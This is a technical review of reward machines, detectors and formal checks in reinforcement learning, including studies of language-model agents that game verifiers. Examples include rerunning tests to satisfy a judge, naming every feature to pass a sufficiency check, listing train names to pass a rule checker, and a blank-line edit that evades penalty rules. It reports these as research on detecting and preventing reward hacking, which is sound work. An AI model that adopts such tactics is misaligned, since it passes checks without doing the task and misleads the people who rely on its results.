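A threshold of 5 cm would exclude the flip and still detect a brick on its way to being stacked, as long as the robot raises it that high. This is a small advantage over a reward proportional to height, which would still give something for flipping. But the higher threshold also accepts a brick standing on end. Measuring the height of the brick's centre instead excludes the flip, but the centre of a brick on end is as high as that of a stacked one. A better test for stacking would check that the underside of one brick touches the top of the other.

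### Testing detectors one at a time

Event detectors are easier to test than a dense reward program in one respect, because each has a definite correct output. A tester can place the brick in a dozen positions and check whether the "lifted" detector is right in each. A dense reward program might return 0.37 for one position and 0.42 for another, and there is often no agreed correct value for either, so the tester can only check comparisons, such as whether stacking scores higher than flipping.

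Testing each event detector separately also shows which one is least reliable, which a success rate for the whole task would not reveal. In one experiment with Prob-IRM, simple trained classifiers replaced the original sensors. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of real events detected, was 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for the decorations that the agent must not break, the lowest of the eight detectors.

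Developers can get much of the same benefit from ordinary code if they write each detector as a separate function and test it. An automaton requires this separation, but developers still have to anticipate cases like the upside-down brick. A detector may also be large, for example when a neural network recognizes gold in an image or a language model judges whether an event occurred.

A detector's high test accuracy may not last, because training the agent changes the detector's inputs. Suppose that look-alikes make up 1% of the rocks in a test set, and that the detector accepts 80% of them but makes no other mistakes. Its accuracy is 99.2%. If an agent then trains on the detector's labels and learns to dig only at look-alikes, the detector is right about only 20% of the rocks it receives. Li and colleagues measured their detectors on episodes of random behaviour, which would not reveal this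 problem. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, however, they also kept training the detectors on data from the learning agent. This would also help against exploits if someone can supply the true labels for the new data.

### How far one false event reaches

In a reward machine, a falsely detected event can earn its own reward, and it also moves the machine to a state where other events count. How much more the agent can earn depends on whether those later events could happen without the earlier one actually happening.

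| Task | False event | Can the next event still happen? | Reward the agent can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| mining | "gold" | yes, anyone can walk to the depot | the full reward |
| DoorKey | "agent has the key" | no, the door stays locked | 0.2 for the key |
| bricks, with a contact test for stacking | "lifted" | no, the brick is still on the table | the reward for lifting |
| bricks, with a height test for stacking | "lifted" | yes, the flip also passes as stacking | the full reward |

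In the mining task, one false gold event opens every later stage because the automaton never checks for the gold again. In DoorKey, the door will not open without a key, so the environment makes this check itself. Ordering the stages protects the reward only if later events depend on earlier ones in the environment as well as in the automaton.

A designer can add that dependence by replacing "at the depot" with "gold on the depot's scales". If the second detector also accepts the look-alike 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the first one's, the look-alike's value falls from 0.619 to 0.495, assuming a single attempt. This is still more than the 0.358 for real gold, and it would take four independent checks to bring the value below that, to 0.317. If all the detectors use the same camera and make the same mistakes, adding more doesn't lower the value.

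## Whether people and software find faults in an automaton before training

Even with a perfect labelling function, an automaton can reward the wrong sequence of events. Advocates argue that someone can find such a fault before training, because the automaton is finite and has an exact meaning. Software can answer several useful questions about an automaton with certainty, but people are much less reliable, at least when they read the logical formulas from which many automata come.

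### Questions that software can always answer

Software can answer each of these questions about a simple reward machine by exploring a finite graph.

| Question | Method | A fault it would find |
|---|---|---|
| Can the machine reach every state? | follow all transitions from the start state | a stage whose reward no event trace can earn |
| Does any loop earn a net reward? | compare the best totals of longer and longer paths | picking up and dropping a key for 0.1 per round |
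| Do two machines always give the same rewards? | run both on the same events and look for a difference | a repair that also changed an unrelated stage |
| Can a forbidden sequence earn the final reward? | run the machine beside a small automaton that tracks the sequence | payment for a parcel that the robot dropped on the way |

The loop test works because a path with n transitions through n states must visit some state twice. If that path earns more than every shorter path to the same state, the loop inside it has a net gain. The graph is seldom too large to check for machines like those in ARM-FM. Ten events can combine in 1,024 ways, so a machine with four states has at most 4,096 cases to check.

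The tests do not extend to the more general kind of reward machine, whose transitions can contain arbitrary code.

### Searching for a forbidden sequence

Suppose a robot must bring a parcel to a door. Its reward machine has the states u₀ (no parcel), u₁ (has parcel) and u₂ (delivered). The event "parcel" moves it from u₀ to u₁, and "door" moves it from u₁ to u₂ for a reward of 1. The machine ignores the event "dropped". The designer wants to know whether the robot can earn the reward after dropping the parcel and leaving it behind.

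To find out, software runs a second automaton alongside the machine. The second automaton is in state m₁ if the robot has dropped the parcel since last picking it up, and in m₀ otherwise. The software searches from the pair (u₀, m₀), trying every event one at a time.

| Current pair | parcel | dropped | door |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, m₀ | u₁, m₀ | u₀, m₁ | no change |
| u₁, m₀ | no change | u₁, m₁ | u₂, m₀, reward 1 |
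| u₀, m₁ | u₁, m₀ | no change | no change |
| u₁, m₁ | u₁, m₀ | no change | **u₂, m₁, reward 1** |

The bold entry is the fault. Tracing it back to the start gives the shortest event trace that triggers it: parcel, dropped, door. The designer can fix the fault by adding a transition from u₁ back to u₀ for "dropped". A second search then does not reach the pair (u₁, m₁), which proves that no trace of any length earns the reward after an unrepaired drop. Testing individual episodes could not prove this, because there are infinitely many traces.

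The search treats every sequence of events as possible, so it can also raise false alarms. For DoorKey, it might report a trace in which the agent opens the locked door before it has the key. A person or a model of the environment has to rule out such traces.

The search also cannot find faults in the labelling function, because it treats "parcel", "dropped" and "door" only as symbols. If a programmer accidentally swapped the code for two detectors, every check on the automaton would still give the same result.

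The checks find faults only if someone runs them. Castanyer and colleagues published a robot automaton that contains a positive reward cycle, and they mention formal verification only as a way for future systems to correct their own automata.

### Why free-form code is harder to check

No software can answer these questions for every possible reward program, as the following function shows. P is any other program, and `finishes(P, n)` runs P for n steps and returns whether it has stopped.

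```python
def reward(event, memory):
    memory["n"] += 1
    if event == "door" and finishes(P, memory["n"]):
        return 1.0
    return 0.0
```

If episodes can be arbitrarily long, this function can give a reward only if P eventually stops. A tool that could always determine whether a reward program ever gives a reward could therefore determine whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

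Few people would write such a reward, and many real reward programs are much easier to check. Code that reads only named events and stores two true-or-false flags has four possible memory states, so software can turn it into an automaton and run the same tests. Code that adds up distances or counts steps takes more work to check, but software can often still reach an answer.

A time limit removes the theoretical obstacle because it leaves only finitely many possible episodes, but there are still too many to try one by one. With seven actions and 640 steps, DoorKey-8×8 has about 10⁵⁴¹ action sequences. A practical tool has to check many of them together, and it may stop without an answer. The advantage of an automaton is that these checks always finish.

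### Counterexamples from the agent's experience

Another way to find faults is to compare an automaton with what happens in training. *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, LARL-RM, that does this. A language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, lists the steps for a driving task while playing the role of an expert on American traffic rules. In response to further prompts, it matches the steps to named events and arranges them into an automaton that accepts some event traces and rejects others.

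This automaton serves only as advice about which traces could earn a reward. A separate program looks for the smallest reward machine that agrees with both the advice and the traces recorded so far, trying one state first, then two, and so on. The agent trains with the resulting machine, and after each episode the system compares the rewards the machine predicted with those the environment gave. If they differ, the system stores the trace as a counterexample and learns a new reward machine. If the trace earned a positive reward but the language model's automaton rejects it, the system adds the trace to the prompt and requests a new automaton.

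In one test, a simulated car had to reach an intersection by any route and cross it when the light was green and the way was clear. The language model's automaton wrongly required the car to pass through another intersection first. A trip that earned the reward without meeting this requirement served as a counterexample, and the next automaton did not include it.

LARL-RM's correction catches only automata that reject too much. It calls the proposed automaton compatible if the automaton accepts every trace that ends with a positive reward. An automaton that accepts every trace therefore passes, although it gives no useful advice.

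| Error | New prompt to the language model? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| the automaton rejects a route that earns a reward | yes, once the agent takes that route | it has rejected a rewarded trace |
| the automaton accepts traces that earn nothing | no | compatibility allows this |
| the environment rewards crossing on red, and the automaton accepts it | no | the two agree |
| neither the events nor the environment's reward include cyclists | no | hitting a cyclist changes nothing in the comparison |
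| a detector reports green on red, and the reward relies on it | no | the trace and the reward contain the same mistake |

The second error does little harm, because the separately learned reward machine still has to match the rewards the agent receives. The last three can lead to gaming. An agent that games the environment's reward gets the reward that an accurate reward machine predicts, so it produces no counterexample. To expose the gaming, someone who knows the true objective would have to reject an episode that the environment rewarded.

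Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues prove that LARL-RM almost surely converges to an optimal policy if episodes are long enough. For an environment with 25 states, a true reward machine with three states and proposed automata with at most four, the proof requires episodes of at least 800 steps. It covers the worst case for the language model's advice, which the system abandons after a fixed number of failed attempts. But it treats the environment's own rewards as correct, so "optimal" means optimal for those rewards. They also report 30% faster convergence in two traffic tasks with five runs each, but this measures learning speed, not gaming.

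### A language model as the judge

In ARM-FM, Castanyer and colleagues had open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families write a reward machine, labelling code and instructions for each of 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks. This produced far more automata than people could comfortably read, so another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, scored whether the results were correct.

Larger models did better, and Qwen3-32B was among the strongest. The judge scored the automaton and the labelling code separately, and Mistral-Small was better at writing a valid automaton than at writing correct code to detect its events. A reward needs both parts to be correct, so if a model got each part right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, only 81% of its rewards would be free of errors.

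The judge belongs to the same family as some of the models it assessed, though it generated none of the automata. It could share those models' misunderstandings of a task or prefer their style. The evidence therefore supports the ranking of models better than any claim about how many of the 1,000 automata were correct.

Some of the judging didn't require a language model. Software could have tested each automaton for unreachable states and positive reward cycles. XLand-MiniGrid also stores every task's goal, such as holding a certain object, in a formal language, so a program could have run the generated detectors in the simulator and checked whether the automaton finished exactly when the agent reached the goal.

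### People reading specifications

Someone has to say what is forbidden before the forbidden-sequence search can run, and a person often has to judge whether an automaton or formula expresses the intended task. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people make such judgements. They showed 62 adults specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid, written in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities and time intervals. For each specification, participants decided whether every plan satisfying it would win the game, some of those plans could lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

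Participants were right in 45% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" could expect to score 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a losing plan. Missing a losing plan is the worst kind of mistake for preventing gaming, because a gaming agent would look for a plan that satisfies the specification but loses the game. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

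Each specification appeared as a formula, indented English or a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, though the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 who rated themselves most familiar with formal methods were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. The specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

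Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

### People writing specifications

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) report in *Little Tricky Logic* that writing a formula is harder than reading one. They studied linear temporal logic, the kind used for the coffee task, in which G means "always", F means "at some point" and X means "at the next step". After a preliminary round with 90 students, they asked three groups to translate between English and formulas in both directions.

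| Group | Wrong translations into English | Wrong translations into logic |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used the logic | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". In the coffee task, this would turn G ¬vase into ¬vase, which forbids breaking the vase only at the first step, so the agent could break it later without violating the formula.

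Even some researchers made another mistake when asked to write that a red light is on exactly once. They wrote a formula equivalent to F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which requires only that the light is on at some moment and off at every later one. A light that flashes fifty times and then stops also satisfies it, because the light stays off after the last flash. If a designer made the same mistake with the event "bell rung", a robot could ring the bell fifty times and still get full reward.

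Software would translate both faulty formulas into automata correctly, and checking each automaton against its formula would find nothing wrong. The participants in this study worked on abstract formulas without a tool to test them, so practitioners who have such tools may catch more of their mistakes. But Greenman and colleagues warn that a tool gives no counterexample if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way.

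### Rules that an agent satisfies by avoiding them

One formula in the study requires that whenever the red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that. A light that never comes on satisfies this formula, because a rule of the form "if A, then B" holds when A never happens. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. Several participants instead took the formula to mean that the light blinks forever.

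A learning agent can satisfy a rule of the form "whenever A happens, B must happen later" by preventing A. Suppose a designer writes G(parcel → F door), meaning that whenever the robot picks up a parcel, it later reaches the door with it. The robot gets a reward of 1 at the end of a fixed-length episode if the formula holds. Three parcels are waiting, each delivery succeeds 90% of the time, and a failed delivery can't be repeated. The robot is therefore certain to get the reward only if it never picks up a parcel.

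| Behaviour | Expected reward | Expected deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| stays idle | 1 | 0 |
| attempts one delivery | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| attempts all three | 0.729 | 2.7 |

The robot's best policy under the formula is to do nothing. Adding "and picks up at least one parcel" rules out idling, but the best policy is then to attempt one delivery and ignore the other two. A reward machine that rewards each delivery avoids the problem, because an idle robot triggers no rewarded transition. The risk is greatest when a designer translates conditional rules into an automaton and rewards the agent for not breaking them.

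Software can look for vacuous satisfaction by deleting every transition that requires A and testing whether the automaton can still accept. The automaton in the parcel example can, because it accepts from the start. But vacuous satisfaction isn't always a fault. A robot that must slow down near people should pass if it meets nobody, but not if it turns its camera to the wall to avoid detecting them. The automaton can't distinguish these two cases.

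Examples may help people notice such cases. Greenman and colleagues think their participants might have avoided the blinking-light mistake if the question had also asked for a sequence that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. Siu and colleagues likewise suggest showing example plans beside a specification. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), a team with a background in logic refined formulas for dangerous traffic situations using STL Debugger, a tool that generates example behaviours. The team found the tool useful even for experts, but this is its own experience rather than a controlled comparison.

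### Goals compared with rewards

None of these studies asked people to find the same faults in an automaton and in ordinary code. The closest comparison is *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025), which tested people without expertise in AI on two kinds of specification. A goal listed facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is at the desk". A reward was a table of scores for taking certain actions while certain facts were true. One group watched a robot or self-driving car perform a task and wrote a specification that would produce the same behaviour. Another group read specifications and chose which of three videos matched each one.

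| Test | Participants | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| writing, original videos | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| writing, videos that show when facts stop being true | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| writing, one task, scores for facts alone | 15 | 67% | 67% |
| predicting behaviour | 15 | 93% | 91% |

Participants wrote goals faster, in about 82 seconds compared with 149, and most found them easier, but goals did not make them more accurate. The high prediction scores contrast with the results for capture the flag. Choosing the right video from three is easier than checking whether every possible plan wins, and Rani and colleagues caution that their tasks were small and had no element of chance.

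The most frequent mistake with goals was including a temporary fact. For example, participants wrote that the robot should be holding the suitcase, although it had put the suitcase down by the end of the video. They were describing the steps of the task rather than its final state. A reward machine would let them write "holding the suitcase" as an intermediate stage, so the format might suit how they thought about the task. Rani and colleagues leave tests of reward machines to future work. People who wrote such a stage would also have to decide what happens if the robot drops the suitcase. ARM-FM's language model missed this kind of case for the key in UnlockPickup.

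## Formal checks as rewards for language-model agents

Developers also use formal checks to reward language models that repair software, operate a computer or explain decisions. Most of these rewards resemble reward machines in testing named conditions, but few move through a fixed automaton. The closest is *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), which has a graph of stages with permitted transitions but uses a language model to decide which stage the agent is in. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) and *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) study checks without automaton states, in which a program scores one finished answer. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) uses a true automaton but hides its state from the agent.

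### A plan as a graph of stages

Lean4AgenticRL trains agents to fix bugs and to carry out tasks on a computer's command line. Each step consists of some reasoning, a command and the command's result. The usual reward for such agents is the outcome, 1 if the final tests pass and −1 if they fail, which gives useful and useless steps the same credit. Wang and colleagues add a reward for each stage of the work:

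1. The agent explores the task and writes a plan in English.
2. A larger language model translates the plan into Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The translation is a graph of stages, with conditions for entering and leaving each one.
3. After the agent has carried out the plan, a language model assigns every step to a stage. From one step to the next, it can stay in the same stage, advance, or go back along a loop that the plan contains.
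4. If a stage has met its exit conditions, its steps receive a stage reward of 1, and otherwise −1.

For a bug, the usual stages are exploring the code, reproducing the bug, fixing it, verifying the fix and creating the patch. Lean or Python code tests the exit conditions that a program can decide, and a language model judges those that need interpretation, such as whether a change addresses the cause of the bug. The model must base its verdict on commands and their results, not on the agent's statement that the tests passed.

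Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee covers translating the plan, assigning the steps or judging the conditions. Lean ensures that the verdict on a stage follows from the individual judgements, but it can't ensure that they are true. A false judgement has the same effect as the false gold in the mining task.

### How much a stage is worth

The reward for a step combines the outcome α and the stage reward β:

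r = α + wβ, where w is 0.5 if the attempt succeeds and 0.2 if it fails.

A further set of rules can penalize single steps, which lowers their reward to −1 unless it is already lower.

| Attempt | Stage | Reward for a step | With a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | passes | 1.5 | −1 |
| succeeds | fails | 0.5 | −1 |
| fails | passes | −0.8 | −1 |
| fails | fails | −1.2 | −1.2 |

Without penalties, every step of a successful attempt earns more than any step of a failed one. But the training algorithm uses relative rewards, so a failed attempt can still earn a large reward for passing a stage. Within a group of attempts at the same task, the algorithm subtracts the average reward for a stage and divides by the standard deviation. If every attempt fails and half of a stage's steps belong to attempts that passed it, rewards of −0.8 and −1.2 become +1 and −1. The division cancels the small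 weight of 0.2 on passing a stage.

Wang and colleagues apply the stage rewards and penalties only to groups in which no attempt succeeds or at least 75% do. The agent learns least from the outcome in these groups. But when no attempt succeeds, an attempt can score higher than the others only by passing stages, whether or not the agent has made real progress.

### Rerunning the same test

Wang and colleagues anticipated that an agent might satisfy the judge with empty rituals. For example, a stage may require repeated attempts to fix something and try again. The agent could rerun the same test several times without fixing anything, and the judge might accept this. They therefore added six rules, written in Lean and Python, that penalize:

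- the third consecutive run of the same command
- commands that do nothing or only wait
- commands that only print fixed text
- scripts that only print fixed text
- a step without a command, unless it is the last
- rerunning a command within a stage without changing anything.

The rules only impose penalties, so an agent can't earn reward from them. The table applies the first and last rules to four invented command sequences.

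| Commands | Third consecutive run | Rerun without a change |
|---|---|---|
| test, test, test | penalty | penalty |
| test, list files, test, list files, test | none | penalty |
| test, fix, test, fix, test | none | none |
| test, add a blank line, test, delete it, test | none | none |

The last sequence evades both rules because adding a blank line changes a file. The judge might still reject it, and Wang and colleagues don't report an agent that tried it.

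The penalty is also weaker in some groups than in others. In the group of failed attempts above, a penalized step in a passing stage drops from +1 to about 0, which doesn't discourage the command much. If every attempt succeeds and half of the steps are in passing stages, the penalized step drops from +1 to about −4.

To measure the effect of the rules, Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 updates, once with the penalties and once without. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs.

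| Model | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| before training | 44.0% |
| trained without penalties | 49.4% |
| trained with penalties | 56.0% |

Without penalties, the agent repeated commands 66.8% more often than before training. It printed fixed text and reran commands that only read files. With penalties, it did almost none of this. Wang and colleagues conclude that the unpenalized agent had learned to game the judge. They observed these behaviours, but gave rerunning a test to satisfy "fix and retry" as an example of what could happen.

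The evidence that the rituals were gaming is indirect. Wang and colleagues counted commands but did not report how often the judge wrongly passed a stage in each run, so some of the repetition may have earned no reward. The count also includes only behaviour that the rules cover, so it would leave out a substitute such as the blank line. The higher success rate with penalties makes it less likely that the agent just replaced one useless habit with another.

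None of the six rules needs a theorem prover. An automaton with a few states can detect a third consecutive run if the labelling function reports whether a command is the same as the previous one. Wang and colleagues argue that temporal logic is too weak for other conditions, such as matching every edit with a later test run. That example holds only if every edit needs its own test run, because an automaton would then have to count edits without limit, which it can't do. If one test run may cover several edits, the formula is G(edit → F test), and an automaton needs only two states, "nothing untested" and "untested edit".

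### Stages that pass while the task fails

Wang and colleagues checked the rewards from 1,200 attempts, using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the auditor.

| Part of the reward | Items checked | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| conditions taken from the plan | 32,295 | 8.03% |
| assignment of steps to stages | 20,235 | 6.21% |
| verdict on a stage | 5,912 | 4.84% |

They then reviewed 180 of the auditor's answers and found one mistake. About 286 stages had the wrong verdict, but this figure combines wrong passes with wrong failures, and only wrong passes reward bad work. The most common cause was an attempt too long for the judge to read in full. An agent could learn to exploit this if long output made a pass more likely.

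An agent can also pass a stage because the plan omits a requirement. In one task, the agent had to write text-replacement rules that turn a chess position into every position one legal move later. After 80 training updates, a 27-billion-parameter model passed five of its six stages but only two of the four final tests. Its rules allowed a king to castle out of check, which is illegal. The plan required only the right to castle and an empty path between king and rook, and the agent's rules met both conditions. After 120 updates, the model passed all its stages and all four tests.

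The agent in this example made a mistake rather than gaming the reward. But the other model derives the conditions from a plan the agent writes, so an undemanding plan would make the stage rewards easier to earn. Wang and colleagues reward the planning steps only by outcome, which removes the direct incentive to write such a plan.

The final tests caught the castling error because they compared the output with the rules of chess. Software tests are often less complete. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an audit by Rajan that found 28.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks accept an incorrect patch. The full training raised the smaller model's score on that benchmark from 44.0% to 64.2% and the larger one's from 83.0% to 84.2%, but these scores would count an incorrect patch as correct if it passed the tests.

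### Explanations that name too much

Researchers can measure gaming directly only if they can express the true objective as a number. Arunkumar and colleagues built a task where software can calculate that number. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's tool calls based on ten features, such as the user's role, the target domain and whether the message contains credentials. A language model receives a case, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. A good explanation names exactly the features that determined the decision.

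With 124,416 possible cases, software can try them all. For each decision, it finds every minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, and that no longer does so if any member is left out. The exact reward is

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R),

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. P is the share of the named features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. R is the share of such a reason that the explanation names, taking the reason it covers best.

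Suppose the only minimal sufficient reason consists of three features. A reward that needs less computation might check only whether the named features are enough to settle the decision, or calculate only R.

| Features named | Sufficiency check | R only | Exact reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| all three and five irrelevant ones | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| two of the three | below 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

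Adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so an explanation that names every feature gets the maximum score from both of the rewards that take less compute. Arunkumar and colleagues show an actual answer of this kind from a model trained for 150 updates with the sufficiency check. It named eight features when only three mattered, and scored 1.00 on the check but 0.55 on the exact formula.

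Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the exact reward and on seven kinds of faulty reward, then scored each result with the exact formula on 96 new cases. Before this training, the model scored 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two random seeds. The ranking error is the chance that a reward ranks the worse of two explanations higher. They calculated the table's ranking errors from prepared texts after these runs, but a similar audit before training had already found high errors for the sufficiency check (0.208) and for rewarding the correct decision alone (0.504).

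| Reward in training | Ranking error | Exact score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| sufficiency check | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| R only | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| correct decision only | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| each feature misread with 15% probability | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| similar features treated as one | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| one rule missing from the checker | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
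| a language model reads which features the text names | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The models trained on the sufficiency check and on R alone gamed their rewards. At the end of the first sufficiency run, the check score averaged 0.940 on the new cases, while the exact score had fallen to 0.667. The average number of features named rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first sufficiency run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. Arunkumar and colleagues report these gaps between the two scores, but not the share of gamed answers.

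Other rewards failed without being gamed. Almost every explanation stated the correct decision, so the reward for the decision alone gave nearly all answers full marks, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 updates. Random misreading lowered the exact score about as much as the sufficiency check did, but the model's reward was low too. The checker with a missing rule gave many wrong scores but did little harm, because it still ranked most explanations correctly. The hackability theorem likewise depends on how two rewards rank policies.

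The language-model judge did no measurable harm in its single training run. It had a narrower job than the judge in Lean4AgenticRL. Like a labelling function, it only identified the features a text named, and a program calculated the reward from them. Deciding whether a text mentions credentials is easier than deciding whether a change addresses the cause of a bug, which may explain why the trained model didn't exploit this judge.

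Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the comparison between the sufficiency check and the exact reward ten times with different software and hardware. The check led to a lower exact score every time, by more than two standard errors in seven cases. But the loss was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs, and none of their proposed explanations accounted for the difference. The repeats are therefore good evidence that the check lowers the exact score, but the size of the loss remains uncertain.

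### Listing the examples

A checker can judge every example correctly and still accept an answer that doesn't do what the task intended. In the puzzles that Helff and colleagues used, a model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to write a logical rule that explains the difference. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model can instead write "train 0 goes east", which gives the right answer for both trains without explaining why their directions differ.

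The first checker tests whether the rule gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle. The second renames the trains and cars, keeps their colours and other attributes, and tests the rule again.

| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| a train goes east if it has a red car | accepts | accepts |
| train 0 goes east | accepts | rejects |
| a train goes east if it has car 0 | accepts | rejects |

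The third kind of answer looks like a general rule. GPT-5 gave one that contained a long list of cars. A ban on naming trains would miss this answer, but renaming the cars shows that it isn't a general rule.

Helff and colleagues tested 16 models or settings on 1,000 puzzles each and counted the answers that passed the first check but failed the second. GPT-5 gave 4 such answers and the smaller GPT-5 nano gave 368, while models trained without reinforcement learning on checkable answers gave none. On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano found a real rule for 3%, but it would have scored about 77% under the first check.

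The comparison does not establish that this training caused the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Two versions of the open model OLMo-3 that had such training produced no shortcuts either, although OLMo-3.1, which had more of it, produced 13.

Helff and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 updates, one rewarded by the checker that uses the original names and the other by the checker that uses new names. For the first model, the reward and the score under new names rose together until about update 250. The reward then kept rising while the score under new names stopped improving, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. For the second, the gap stayed near zero. The checker was the only intended difference, but the experiment had only one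 run per checker and covered one type of puzzle.

Renaming doesn't exclude every shortcut. A model could describe each eastbound train in full, for example "one with a short red car and a long blue car", and join the descriptions with "or". If no westbound train fits any of the descriptions, this list would pass both checks, because renaming doesn't change the attributes. Testing the rule on trains outside the puzzle would be more likely to expose the shortcut.

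### Reward without the automaton's state

An agent trained with a reward machine usually receives the machine's state. Allchin withheld the state to find out whether agents would learn it from the reward. In one task, the agent reads a sequence of 0s and 1s, chooses about half of them itself, and earns a reward of 1 if the full sequence contains an even number of 1s. The automaton has two states, "even" and "odd".

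Allchin trained small recurrent networks, not language models, on 153 random automata, then tested whether a simple classifier could read the automaton's state from each network's internal activity. For 106 automata, the classifier mostly failed, although the same kind of network could represent the state when trained to do so. The agents usually earned low rewards in these cases, but on two automata they earned at least 85% of the best possible reward. A preliminary test with Qwen2.5 language models found no such case.

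Agents can therefore earn a high reward without tracking the state, but they rarely did. The reward is the true objective in these tasks, so this isn't gaming. But an agent that has learned a substitute for the state may fail on longer sequences or when the task changes.

### What formal precision bought

In Lean4AgenticRL, exact rules almost eliminated the empty commands they describe, but a language model still judged whether a repair was correct. In the work on explanations, exact calculation exposed the faulty rewards before training and measured the damage afterwards. In the work on trains, precisely defining what should stay the same under renaming removed the incentive to list names, but it was still possible to list descriptions.

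In all three studies, people still had to choose the condition that counted as success. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit in agent benchmarks. Its formal model checks the structural integrity of the path to a score, but it only records the requirement that the outcome test capture the intended task and does not enforce it.

Even the exact reward for explanations depends on such a choice, because people must decide how much weight to give irrelevant features, even when software calculates without error which features matter. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on five real access policies, the model trained on the sufficiency check still named nearly every feature. Its average F₁ was 0.779, the highest of the six models, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for those trained on the exact reward. The differences were within the margin of error, but the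 formula did not penalize the extra features.
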